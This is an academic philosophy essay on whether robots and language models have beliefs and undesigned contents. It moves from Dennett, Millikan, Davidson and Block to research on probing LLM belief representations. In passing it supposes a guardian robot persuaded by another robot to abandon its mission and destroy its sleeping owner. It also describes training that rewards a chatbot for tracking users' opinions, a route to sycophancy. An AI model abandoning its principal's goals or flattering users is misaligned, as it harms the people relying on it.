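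Dennett's example is an American machine with a device for detecting quarters, or 25-cent coins. A quarter normally puts the device into a state he called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs also produce Q, and the device occasionally rejects a good quarter. Physics explains both outcomes equally well. Only the purposes of the people who design, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters-or-slugs, and so make some occurrences of Q mistakes.

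Suppose the device ends up in a drinks machine in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas that American mints struck between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, so standard vending machines can't tell them apart. The device is now supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the state that used to mean "US quarter here" now means "quarter-balboa here", and Dennett renamed it QB.

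Following Millikan, Dennett said that what the device's first acceptance of a Panamanian coin means, after ten years of service in the United States, depends on selection. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is already QB. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and its later ones become QB once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work. Dennett also considered adding a memory, in the form of a counter that stands at 1,435,792 when the device leaves for Panama, but one more click doesn't settle whether the device is still looking for quarters out of habit.

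Fodor and Searle could accept all of this, because they thought the device's "meanings" were just a way of speaking. Dennett applied the same rules to people. He imagined that a man called Jones is moved to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses, and sees one through a window. Dennett's opponents held that Jones must really be thinking either that there is a horse or that there is a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thought there might be no more to find out about Jones than about the coin detector.

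### The robot that guards a sleeper

Most people will feel that Jones has something the coin detector lacks. Dennett's next thought experiment gradually removes that difference. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. You could choose a good site and build a fixed installation, as a plant does, but it couldn't move if somebody ran a motorway through the site. So you build a giant robot that can move, and put the capsule inside.

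You will be unconscious throughout, so the robot has to plan for itself. It needs to find energy, recognise danger and learn from its errors. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with other robots for fuel and fresh water, or form alliances with them. To do this well, it will need to monitor its own states and report on them. It will form its own goals while pursuing the one you gave it, and may spend a century on some of them. Despite your best efforts, another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission and do something that destroys you both.

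On the view that artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot never really plans or decides anything. But Dennett pointed out that the story closely resembles Richard Dawkins's account of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't act quickly or intelligently for themselves, so natural selection has produced bodies and brains that do it for them. People can ignore the interests of their genes, as the robot can ignore the sleeper's. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are borrowed because it exists to protect the sleeper, then ours are borrowed too, because we exist to copy genes.

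The robot's drifting aims make it hard to treat its states like words on a page, which get their meaning from someone else. Suppose that in 2250 the robot agrees to guard another robot's dam in return for electricity. Nobody gave it a thought about the dam. Its owner was asleep before anyone built the dam and never imagined such a thing. The owner's general wish to survive can't supply the thought's content, because that wish doesn't determine whether a given state is about the dam, the river or the other robot, so the robot's own dealings with the dam have to determine this.

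### Whether human thoughts are borrowed too

Dennett's opponents can reply that he used "derived" in two ways. Words on a page derive their content from thoughts that already have content, but natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett himself insisted when he called it "blind and unrepresenting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines original intentionality as intentionality that does not derive from other intentionality. By that definition, human thoughts can have original intentionality even though evolution produced the capacity for them, so showing that human intentionality has a source, as Dennett has, does not show that it is derived.

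This reply preserves a difference between people and the robot, but it is hard to see why that difference should count against the robot. If a blind process can give states content by favouring useful ones, a similar process started by an engineer should be able to do the same. Breeders chose which sheepdogs to keep for their own purposes, but nobody thinks that a dog's idea of where the sheep are belongs to the breeder. The engineer's thoughts matter when nothing else connects a state to what it is about, as with the label on a switch that nobody has ever used. By 2250, the robot's states also have that connection through centuries of success and failure.

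Dennett also concluded that there is often no exact fact about what a thought means. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, it may have misperceived the pellet as a fly or correctly perceived a small, dark, moving thing. Natural selection doesn't settle which, and Dennett held that where two accounts of a function are equally well supported, neither is the true one. Teleosemanticists hope that a careful look at history will do better, but they disagree about the result. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* According to them, Karen Neander holds that a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving objects, whereas Millikan's focus on what helped the consumer of the representation favours food. Neander and Millikan agree about what toads eat and why it helped them, so their disagreement supports Dennett's suspicion that function alone does not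 fix content very finely. This should worry teleosemanticists more than the charge that the content is derived.

Dennett also denied that a designer's intentions are any more decisive than the evolutionary record. If someone sets out to make a pocket watch and produces something that is useless for telling the time but works very well as a paperweight, knowing exactly what the maker intended doesn't tell us how to treat the object.

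### Swampman and the robot from the scrapyard

The robot that lightning assembled in a scrapyard has no designer or ancestors and has learned nothing. Donald Davidson imagined a human counterpart, Swampman, in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman moves into Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and seems to write articles on interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless concluded that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes.

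This verdict is surprising from Davidson, who tied belief to interpretation, because an interpreter would find Swampman as easy to understand as Davidson himself. But Davidson also held that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the circumstances in which the speaker learned them. Millikan argued in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would likewise have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because no history had given its states functions. By the same reasoning, the scrapyard robot believes nothing when it first moves, even if its stored map of the yard is perfect.

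Dispositionalists give the opposite verdict, since for them history matters only where a disposition requires a history. Their case is partly practical. Suppose the scrapyard robot heads for the main gate, finds it locked and tries the side gate. A guard who wants to stop it should reason that it thinks the side gate is open. A colleague who knows about the lightning and refuses to attribute that belief to the robot will have no other way to predict where it goes next.

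Teleosemanticists usually reply that intuitions about such cases are weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they are usually trying to discover the real nature of belief, as chemists discovered the real nature of water, and that being able to recognise water doesn't make anyone an expert on what it is. The reply works if belief has a hidden nature of that kind, but Posłajko and Schwitzgebel both deny that it does.

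Teleosemanticists can also argue from error. If the scrapyard robot's map shows a gate where there is a wall, they can ask in what sense the map is wrong, given that nothing made it a map of the yard. A dispositionalist can answer that the robot drives up to the wall, stops and corrects the map, which shows that it had been relying on there being a gate. This answer works well for a robot with varied behaviour but poorly for the coin detector, which accepts a slug and does nothing further. The argument from error is therefore most convincing for the simplest systems, which few people want to say have beliefs anyway.

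The teleosemantic verdict is harder to accept if the robot can learn. It will soon start to keep the states that help it and lose the others, and the states it keeps will acquire functions. It could then have no beliefs on Monday and many by Friday, although a guard who watched it all week might see no difference. Fodor raised a similar difficulty for Dretske, who needed a line between the period when a state acquires its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken. Fodor asked what marks the end of the first period. A teleosemanticist can say that the states acquire their functions gradually, so the robot is an unclear case on Wednesday. That is reasonable, but it gives up the sharp contrast that made Swampman seem a clear case of a thing without thoughts.

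### Whether training is design

A scrapyard robot is very unlikely to turn up, but engineers train neural networks every day. They choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the output they want. A training program then changes the network's connections in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody specifies the internal states that result, so the process resembles selection as well as design.

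Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to selection for teleosemantics. Arrangements of connections that reduce errors tend to persist, as do traits that help an animal. They note that mutations are random, whereas training moves the connections towards lower loss, but they think this doesn't matter because in both cases there is a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

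Perhaps a more important difference is that animals compete and leave offspring, while training usually alters a single network. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has proposed that things can undergo selection without reproducing, if some last longer than others. Brains probably learn in much the same way, by keeping some connections and weakening others. A teleosemanticist who accepts conditioning as a source of functions will find it hard to exclude training.

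It is also unclear what a language model's states could have the function of tracking, because many language models learn only from text. Stevan Harnad compared the problem for older, symbolic programs to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether language models, which compute with long lists of numbers called vectors, have the same problem. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding". Four concern a representation's links to the senses, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers or to a body of knowledge. The question about meaning concerns the fifth, referential grounding, which is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents.

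Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding requires two things. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have survived a process of selection because it carried that information. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, they explain how a model trained on text could meet both conditions. The text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it. The link is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through instruments and books. The selection can come from further training, in which companies train chatbots to give accurate answers, since whether an answer is accurate depends on how things are. If a state carries information about uranium, and survives this training because that information helps the model give true answers about uranium, it has the function of carrying that information.

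They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough in restricted domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may track the positions of the pieces because doing so improves its predictions. A camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives images could still represent only patterns of pixels if its training rewarded nothing more.

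This account allows for contents that nobody intended, and even for contents that engineers would have tried to prevent. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to tell the truth and asks people to rate its answers, but the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Training will then favour states that carry information about what the user already thinks. On a teleosemantic view, some of the model's states have the function of representing the user's opinions, because that is why they survived. Training differs most clearly from design here, because the functions it produces depend on what was rewarded rather than on what the engineers wanted.

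Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's internal states can be about the world, not that models understand anything or have minds. They suggest that the contents of these states may be alien, because the states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. If so, a sentence of the form "the model believes that P" might never capture those contents exactly.

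Their argument has critics. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, points out that engineers also adjust the internal settings of simple industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, and asks how a model differs if people judge success in both cases. The case of sheepdogs suggests why human judgement can't disqualify a model. But Kryszak's example shows how little the two conditions require. If a controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature meets them, then meeting them is enough for having some content but not for having beliefs. A teleosemanticist needs a further account of what makes a state with content a belief, such as its functional role.

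### What designers' general intentions can explain

Samuel Wheeler takes the opposite approach in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025) and traces the meaning of a model's output to its designers' intentions. Steffen Koch thinks a model uses "Einstein" to refer to Einstein as people do, by picking up the name from others who used it. Wheeler replies that training treats internet posts only as evidence about which words follow which. Similarly, someone could count how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy without considering what the philosophers meant.

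Wheeler thinks a model's words have meaning because its designers succeeded in making something that gives true and relevant answers. They need not have intended any particular answer. For example, he and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and their bank sends it automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The general intentions of the programmers, staff and customers are enough. Wheeler adds that an accidental duplicate of a language model, a "swamp-LLM", would not be telling anyone the truth, however good its answers looked.

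So design can explain contents that no designer thought of. If a model outputs the sentence "Balzac married in Berdychiv", its makers' general aim could give the sentence its meaning even if none of them has read Balzac. But this explains only what outputs mean, and a thermostat's display can show the correct temperature without the thermostat believing it. The explanation also works only for contents that further the designers' aim. It can't explain why a state that tracks the user's opinions should be about those opinions, because the designers aimed for true answers and the state works against that aim. A history of selection explains that case more easily.

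If the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early is a side effect of how its instructions interact, a teleosemanticist has to say that the program does not believe early queen moves are good, however well attributing that belief predicts its play. Its programmers didn't want it to make those moves, and no part of it was selected because it represented them as good. The verdict could be different for a program that learned to play by training and kept some internal state because early queen moves were beating weak opponents. That state might represent such moves as good, and it would then misrepresent them when the program met a stronger player.

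## Representationalism: belief requires the right inner organisation

Most teleosemanticists think selection acts on inner representations. Other representationalists also think belief requires inner representations, but many of them care less about where these came from than about how they are structured and what they do. On their view, a robot could behave exactly as a believer would and still believe nothing, if the wrong sort of inner organisation produced its behaviour.

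### Sentences in the head

Fodor's language of thought is the best-known proposal about what the right organisation is. On this view, a thinker has a stock of basic concepts and combines them by rules into structures that work like sentences. To believe that the trolley is blocking the pallet is to have a sentence with that meaning in one's head and to use it in a certain way. If the thinker used the same sentence differently, it could be a hope instead. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) say in *Against dispositionalism* that the "belief box" metaphor is meant to mark this kind of difference, such as that between believing something and wanting it. The metaphor doesn't imply anything about where in memory the sentence is.

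One argument for the language of thought starts from productivity, the ability to think an apparently unlimited number of new thoughts. Suppose a robot has concepts for 100 objects and 50 relations between them. It can combine these into 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 simple thoughts. If it can also join any two of those with "and", it has another 250 billion. The robot would soon run out of memory if it stored each thought separately, but not if it built them from parts.

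Another argument starts from systematicity, the fact that someone who can think one thought can usually think related ones. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example, someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually also think that the mouse sees the tiger. We would expect this if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order, but it would be harder to explain if each thought were a separate bundle of dispositions.

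These arguments support structured representations more clearly than sentence-like ones. A map that can show the pallet north of the trolley can also show the trolley north of the pallet, and reading it doesn't require a grammar. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum acknowledge that both arguments are controversial and rely mainly on experiments.

### What stored representations explain

In a 1950s experiment, people sorted a deck of cards. Those told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the form of people's beliefs about the task. Someone given the negative instruction recognises a spade as a spade and then has to work out that it is not a diamond or a heart. A dispositionalist can say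 that the two groups had different dispositions, since one was disposed to sort more slowly. But this restates the difference that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to explain.

They make a similar argument about inference. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 flashed too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. When an 8 flashed instead, they were no quicker to respond to a 3. A simple association between the numbers should have sped up responses in both directions, so the result suggests that people unconsciously applied a rule to the structure of the sentence.

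Other findings concern how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do the extremely dull task of turning knobs, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 gave people a good excuse for lying, but $1 did not. On this account, the people paid $1 felt a conflict between their lie and their belief that they were decent, and they removed it by deciding that the task had been fun. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that the psychological laws behind results like this one describe inner states that interact in ways common sense would not predict.

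Some of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence is weaker. After people choose between two albums that they ranked almost equally, they tend to rank the chosen one higher than before and the other lower, and the effect is larger in people with amnesia. They take this as a sign of unconscious dissonance. But first rankings are imprecise, so someone who ranks two albums sixth and seventh may prefer the seventh. If they choose it and later rank it higher, their opinion need not have changed. People who cannot remember their first ranking are also under no pressure to repeat it.

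Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that a belief is a relation to a structured representation, and that scientific psychology determines which relation. The second claim is a form of psychofunctionalism, so it is open to Block's charge of chauvinism. For example, a robot with no self-image to protect might have no tendency to reduce dissonance. A representationalist who wants to allow for robots can keep the first claim and require only that the representation play a more general role in reasoning and action.

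### Schwitzgebel's answer

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalists mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. The cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, or that there is probably beer where her roommate usually puts it. If beliefs are separate stored items, there should be a fact about which of them got her off the couch, but Schwitzgebel doubts that there is.

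He raises a similar problem about what people store. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127. Each of these beliefs is unlikely to have its own entry in memory, and saying that only some do seems arbitrary. His remaining problem is in-between cases, such as Ben and the closed bridge.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could answer the question about the planets. Other things being equal, people take longer to work something out than to retrieve it. So if someone has stored only that there are eight planets, they should be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127. Other things are not always equal, since some memories are slow to retrieve, but the question still has an answer. It may even be easy to answer for a robot, because engineers could delete the entry about Lucky Lager and see whether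 the robot still goes to the fridge.

Representationalists explain many in-between cases by supposing that people store beliefs in separate fragments. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he did not normally consider them together. Similarly, Ben may have stored the news about the bridge in a fragment that he does not consult while driving.

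Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if representations best explain how beliefs behave, then beliefs are representations. They also think that dispositionalists can't explain how beliefs cause anything. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they think a disposition likewise leads to action only when an event, such as the activation of a representation, triggers it.

Schwitzgebel can reply, as before, that this is only a science of human belief, since the experiments were all on people. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, though, he says it is too early to commit to an architecture, because cognitive scientists still disagree about whether the brain's representations are like sentences, maps or neither. He concedes that he would abandon dispositionalism if they ever found the structure that a person has when they believe their daughter is at school. He probably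 doesn't need to concede this much, since his alien would still hate plaid dungarees whatever anyone found in human brains.

To show that belief itself requires the right inner organisation, a representationalist needs an example of a system that behaves as a believer would and lacks only that organisation.

### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block described such a case in 1981, in which a judge and a machine exchange typed messages for an hour. Beforehand, a huge team of programmers has written out a sensible conversation for every series of remarks the judge might make. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

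The size of the table depends on how many remarks the judge can choose from. If there are N possible remarks at each turn, the programmers need N replies for the first turn, N² for the second and Nᵗ for turn t. The whole table has N + N² + … + Nᵗ entries. Even if the judge has only 1,000 possible remarks each time, which is far too few, the table soon becomes enormous:

| Turn | Replies needed for that turn |
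|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ |
| 2 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10³⁰ |
| 27 | 10⁸¹ |

By the 27th remark, the table needs more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which physicists usually estimate at about 10⁸⁰. A robot's table would grow even faster. If the robot has a single bumper that is either pressed or not, and checks it ten times a second, there are 2²⁷⁰ possible histories after 27 seconds, or about 2 × 10⁸¹.

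So nobody will ever build Block's machine. Block replied that this is only a fact about our universe. If matter were infinitely divisible, for example, there might be room for the table, and a theory of what intelligence is should give the right answer in that case too.

An interpretationist can deny that the theory has to cover a machine that converses by looking up answers. Anything in our universe that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour must be doing something cleverer than that, so good conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence. But this reply treats behaviour as evidence for the right kind of processing, which is close to what Block wanted to show.

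Otherwise, the interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, since no other description predicts its replies as briefly. It could even have undesigned beliefs. Each programmer might write sensible replies about travel without anyone noticing that together the replies always steer people away from ferries. But suppose the machine appears to believe that the last ferry leaves at six, and an engineer changes "six" to "seven" in one entry. The machine will now give a different answer at one point in one conversation and the same answers everywhere else. In a system with a stored belief about the ferry, changing that belief would affect every answer that depended on it. An interpretationist has to say that this difference doesn't affect whether the machine believes anything.

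A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel can say that the machine matches only part of the stereotype, because it has no experiences and draws no conclusions. That fits most people's reaction, but it depends heavily on what counts as drawing a conclusion. If a cognitive disposition is just a pattern in what the machine would write, the table has it. But if it requires one inner state to bring about another in an orderly way, the surface facts include some facts about organisation. Networks of behavioural dispositions are enough for Schwitzgebel's more permissive belief*, so the machine may well believe* that the last ferry leaves at six.

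Functionalists have the easiest reply. Their definitions require several states that interact, such as a belief and a desire that together cause an action, and the machine has only its current place in the table. But a critic could count all the places at which the machine would go on to say that the ferry leaves at six as one state, and all those at which it would act as if it wanted to be helpful as another. To rule out such artificial groupings, functionalists have to say how separate and unified a state must be. If the standard is too strict, it may also rule out Block's Martians, or a neural network that spreads its information over millions of connections.

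### The body steered by radio

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and behaves like a person but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. If the computer works from a lookup table, the story adds little to Block's, but if there is a thinker at the other end, it raises a new problem. Suppose the nursing robot has no control program, and an operator, Ewa, steers it from another city using its cameras and microphones. She makes it go to the drawer, look surprised when the pills are missing, and ask who moved them.

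An interpretationist who knows nothing of Ewa will attribute beliefs to the robot that predict its behaviour well. But Ewa may know that the pills are in the fridge and be testing how the nurses react. If the robot still believes that they are in the drawer, then a glove puppet could have beliefs that its puppeteer lacks. The interpretationist can avoid this by interpreting the robot and Ewa together, which also helps to predict what will happen when her shift ends. But this requires looking beyond the robot's behaviour to decide what to interpret.

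The robot stops moving if somebody cuts the radio link, but this doesn't show that it has no dispositions of its own, because a human body also stops moving if somebody cuts its connections to the brain. Distance can't be the difference either. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?", surgeons remove his brain and keep it in a vat, from which it controls his body by radio, and it would be odd to say that he has lost his beliefs. A dispositionalist has a better reply, which is that the robot's movements carry out Ewa's plans, while Dennett's carry out his own. That seems right, but it depends on what produces the behaviour, which superficialists wanted to leave out. They could instead accept that the robot believes*, but then the glove puppet might believe* too if its puppeteer were consistent enough.

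A functionalist can say that the states with the right causes and effects are in Ewa's head, so the beliefs are hers. This answer works well for one operator, but Block had already imagined replacing her with an entire population, in which each person follows a few simple rules and the whole network has the organisation of a single mind. None of these people needs to know anything about pills. If organisation is enough, the robot and the population together have a belief about the drawer, which many people find incredible. The functionalist could rule this out by adding that a mind can't have other minds as parts. Block replied with a case in which tiny intelligent creatures gradually replace the matter in your body and behave just as the original particles did, which would hardly stop you from having beliefs.

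A representationalist agrees with the functionalist about Ewa and faces the same question about the population. Requiring inner organisation helps explain why the lookup table is not a believer, but it doesn't determine whose organisation counts.

### Representations that nobody put there

Suppose Ewa avoids the west lift on wet days because she has noticed that it sticks. She has never told anyone. Her company records her work, trains a neural network to imitate it, and puts the network in control of the robot. The robot avoids the west lift on wet days too, although neither the engineers nor Ewa intended this.

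Engineers might find a state inside the robot's network that activates when it rains and lowers the robot's estimate of the chance that the lift will work. If the same state also affects the robot's route, estimated arrival time and advice to visitors, a representationalist can say that the robot believes the lift sticks in the rain. Nobody wrote the representation or designed a component to carry it, so the belief is undesigned. Fodor thought that people are born with their language of thought, but even he could allow that a thinker uses inborn concepts to build sentences that nobody planned.

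The engineers might instead find unrelated habits, each linking a certain combination of rain, time and destination to a certain turn. The robot would take the same routes and could give the same advice. On a non-realist view such as Posłajko's, it could still believe the same thing about the lift, since the same criteria for ascribing beliefs apply. A representationalist would deny this, as Fodor denied that the chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Both views allow for beliefs that were not designed, but only non-realism allows for beliefs without a corresponding inner state.

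Representationalists can allow some tacit beliefs. A robot that has stored "the lift sticks in the rain" and "it is raining" could count as tacitly believing that the lift may stick today, even before it combines the two. But the chess program has stored nothing that implies its supposed opinion about queens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that such verdicts will often surprise people, and say that any scientifically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". That is a serious problem if we ascribe beliefs to predict what a robot will do, and a smaller one if we ascribe them to repair it.

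### What a belief would look like in a neural network

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. It has no list of sentences that engineers can read, so researchers try to work out what the activations represent. They often train a probe, a small separate program that uses only the activations to predict some fact, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true.

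Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what such a probe would have to find for it to count as belief-like. They are looking for an internal mark by which the model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, or gives them degrees of confidence, and which it then uses in deciding what to write. Such a mark would do some of the work of Fodor's belief box, because a model can represent what a sentence means without taking it to be true. They set four conditions:

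- Accuracy: on questions that the model ought to be able to answer, the mark should usually be right.
- Coherence: if the model gives "Paris is in France" a confidence of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05. The mark should also work for combinations of sentences, and rewording a sentence should not change it.
- Uniformity: the same mark, read in the same way, should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
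- Use: the model should rely on the mark in producing its output, as a believer relies on beliefs.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers, where a mark for truth will nearly always agree with a mark for what most Westerners believe, so they can't tell from accuracy which one the model has. Coherence doesn't help much, because a mark for what is true in some imaginary world could also be coherent. To test for use, researchers can alter the activations so that the model marks a true sentence as false, and see whether its answers get worse. But it is hard to predict how behaviour should change, since a true belief helps a liar as much as an honest speaker.

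None of the four conditions requires a designer to have intended the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could track the truth even if its training only rewards it for predicting words. Evolution rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A model could likewise develop an internal marker for truth because it helps predict text, even if no one designed it to.

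The accuracy condition makes some undesigned beliefs harder to find. A model could have false beliefs about one subject if its mark was accurate on other subjects. But a model trained entirely on misleading text might reasonably reach many false conclusions, and it would then fail the condition. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, as Lewis's principle of charity does, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test and did less to explain why a model performs well. These are good reasons for researchers to start with accuracy, though they don't show that a thoroughly deceived machine has no beliefs.

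The uniformity condition also partly reflects what researchers need. A model might mark truth differently for every subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They add that better techniques could reveal uniformity where today's probes find none. It would be strange for a realist to say that a network acquired a belief when somebody improved the probe, so the realist should treat uniformity as a guide to finding beliefs rather than as part of what beliefs are.

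### Representations without a settled will

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy conditions from most of the main theories of representation. Besides the appeal to selection, they discuss theories that require a representation to carry information, influence behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, or have a structure that matches what it represents.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, so the activations carried information about the board. This left open whether the model used that information, since a probe might have computed the position from a record of the moves. But when the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the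 model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with GPT-3, a model that had only processed text. Given a few examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, it could also match names for blues, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to one another.

They also discuss a real counterpart to Block's machine. Researchers trained a small network to do clock addition, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. An ordinary clock has only 12 × 12 = 144 such sums, so a table of them would be easy to store. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. With more training it developed a general method, which amounts to moving around a circle, and then lost the memorised answers. The difference in organisation affected its behaviour because the memorised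 table was incomplete. Block's machine is a problem for behaviour-based views only because its programmers have supplied a response for every case.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have beliefs, since beliefs also have to guide action. A model may behave quite differently after a small change in the wording of a prompt, which makes it hard to see its outputs as steps towards a goal. Newer systems that write and test software over many steps look more like agents, because they break a task into parts, follow a plan and revise it when something fails. But a user sets their goals, many start each session with no memory of the last, and several layers of training and instruction influence their behaviour in conflicting ways.

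The doubt applies to representationalists too, because they require a representation to play the right part in behaviour. But Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists can settle the question more easily than interpretationists, who have only limited behaviour as evidence. Researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, so they should gradually learn what its representations do. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions on representation to some degree, and this would fit the hallway robot too, but they think the case for language models is much stronger.

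### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside will settle as much as this. They object mainly that current probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they take accepting something to mean treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one thinks it is true. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts.

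Suppose a parcel robot learns to handle one supplier's boxes as if they contained glass. Engineers find a state that comes on for these boxes and makes the robot move slowly. The robot may believe that there is glass inside, or it may only treat the boxes that way because breakages are expensive. Either would explain the state and the careful handling. To tell them apart, the engineers could ask the robot to list the contents for a stocktake, when nothing can break. They could also show it that several of the boxes contain towels. If it still handles the next box like glass but lists its contents as towels, it was probably just being careful.

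Friedman and Duede add that what researchers find depends on what they look for. In Othello-GPT, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede compare starting with a model's insides to studying an ostrich feather to learn about flight. They recommend first observing the model in many different conversations, varying its training and instructions, the user's requests, the tools available and how much of the conversation it can draw on. Once researchers have a hypothesis about its behaviour, they can look inside the model to test it. Friedman and Duede think researchers may not need to decide whether the model has beliefs to answer many practical questions.

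This is a claim about how to study machines, so it doesn't show that Block was wrong about the lookup table. Representationalists have little reason to resist the claim, because on their theory the state inside the parcel robot is a belief only if it plays the right part in what the robot does, and nobody can find out which part it plays by watching the robot lift boxes. They would still want the engineers to check that the same state was at work during the stocktake.

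## What tests on language models show

Language models are much easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question in many ways, in separate conversations so that no answer influences the next, and they can retrain it and ask again. Some have used these methods to test whether a model's words and decisions are consistent with each other, as a believer's would be. Others have trained models on one thing and checked whether they also learned something else. Undesigned beliefs are most likely to appear in this unintended learning.

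### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested interpretationism numerically in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer can summarize a model's opinion about a case as a single number and use it to predict what the model will say and do.

One test case is a 70-year-old man with no diabetes and no high blood pressure, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease. The model answers 16 questions about him, each in a separate prompt. Three ask how likely the disease is, as a number between 0 and 1, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One asks only whether to screen him, and 12 also describe the stakes, in three ways at four levels each. In one of these prompts, the rule is to screen him if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent. In another,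 missing a real case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offers a bet that gains nine points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't. A model that decides only by expected result should make the same decision in all three.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 patients, and 500 cases in each of two other domains. In one, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the other, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

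Their statistical model supposes that the language model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. If P is the probability that it answers yes to a particular decision question, then

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)]

Here P / (1 − P) is the odds of a yes, and z / (1 − z) is the odds that the language model gives to the disease. α and β vary only with the question, and z varies only with the patient. Together, α and β determine the tipping point, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. β also determines how sharply the answers change around that point.

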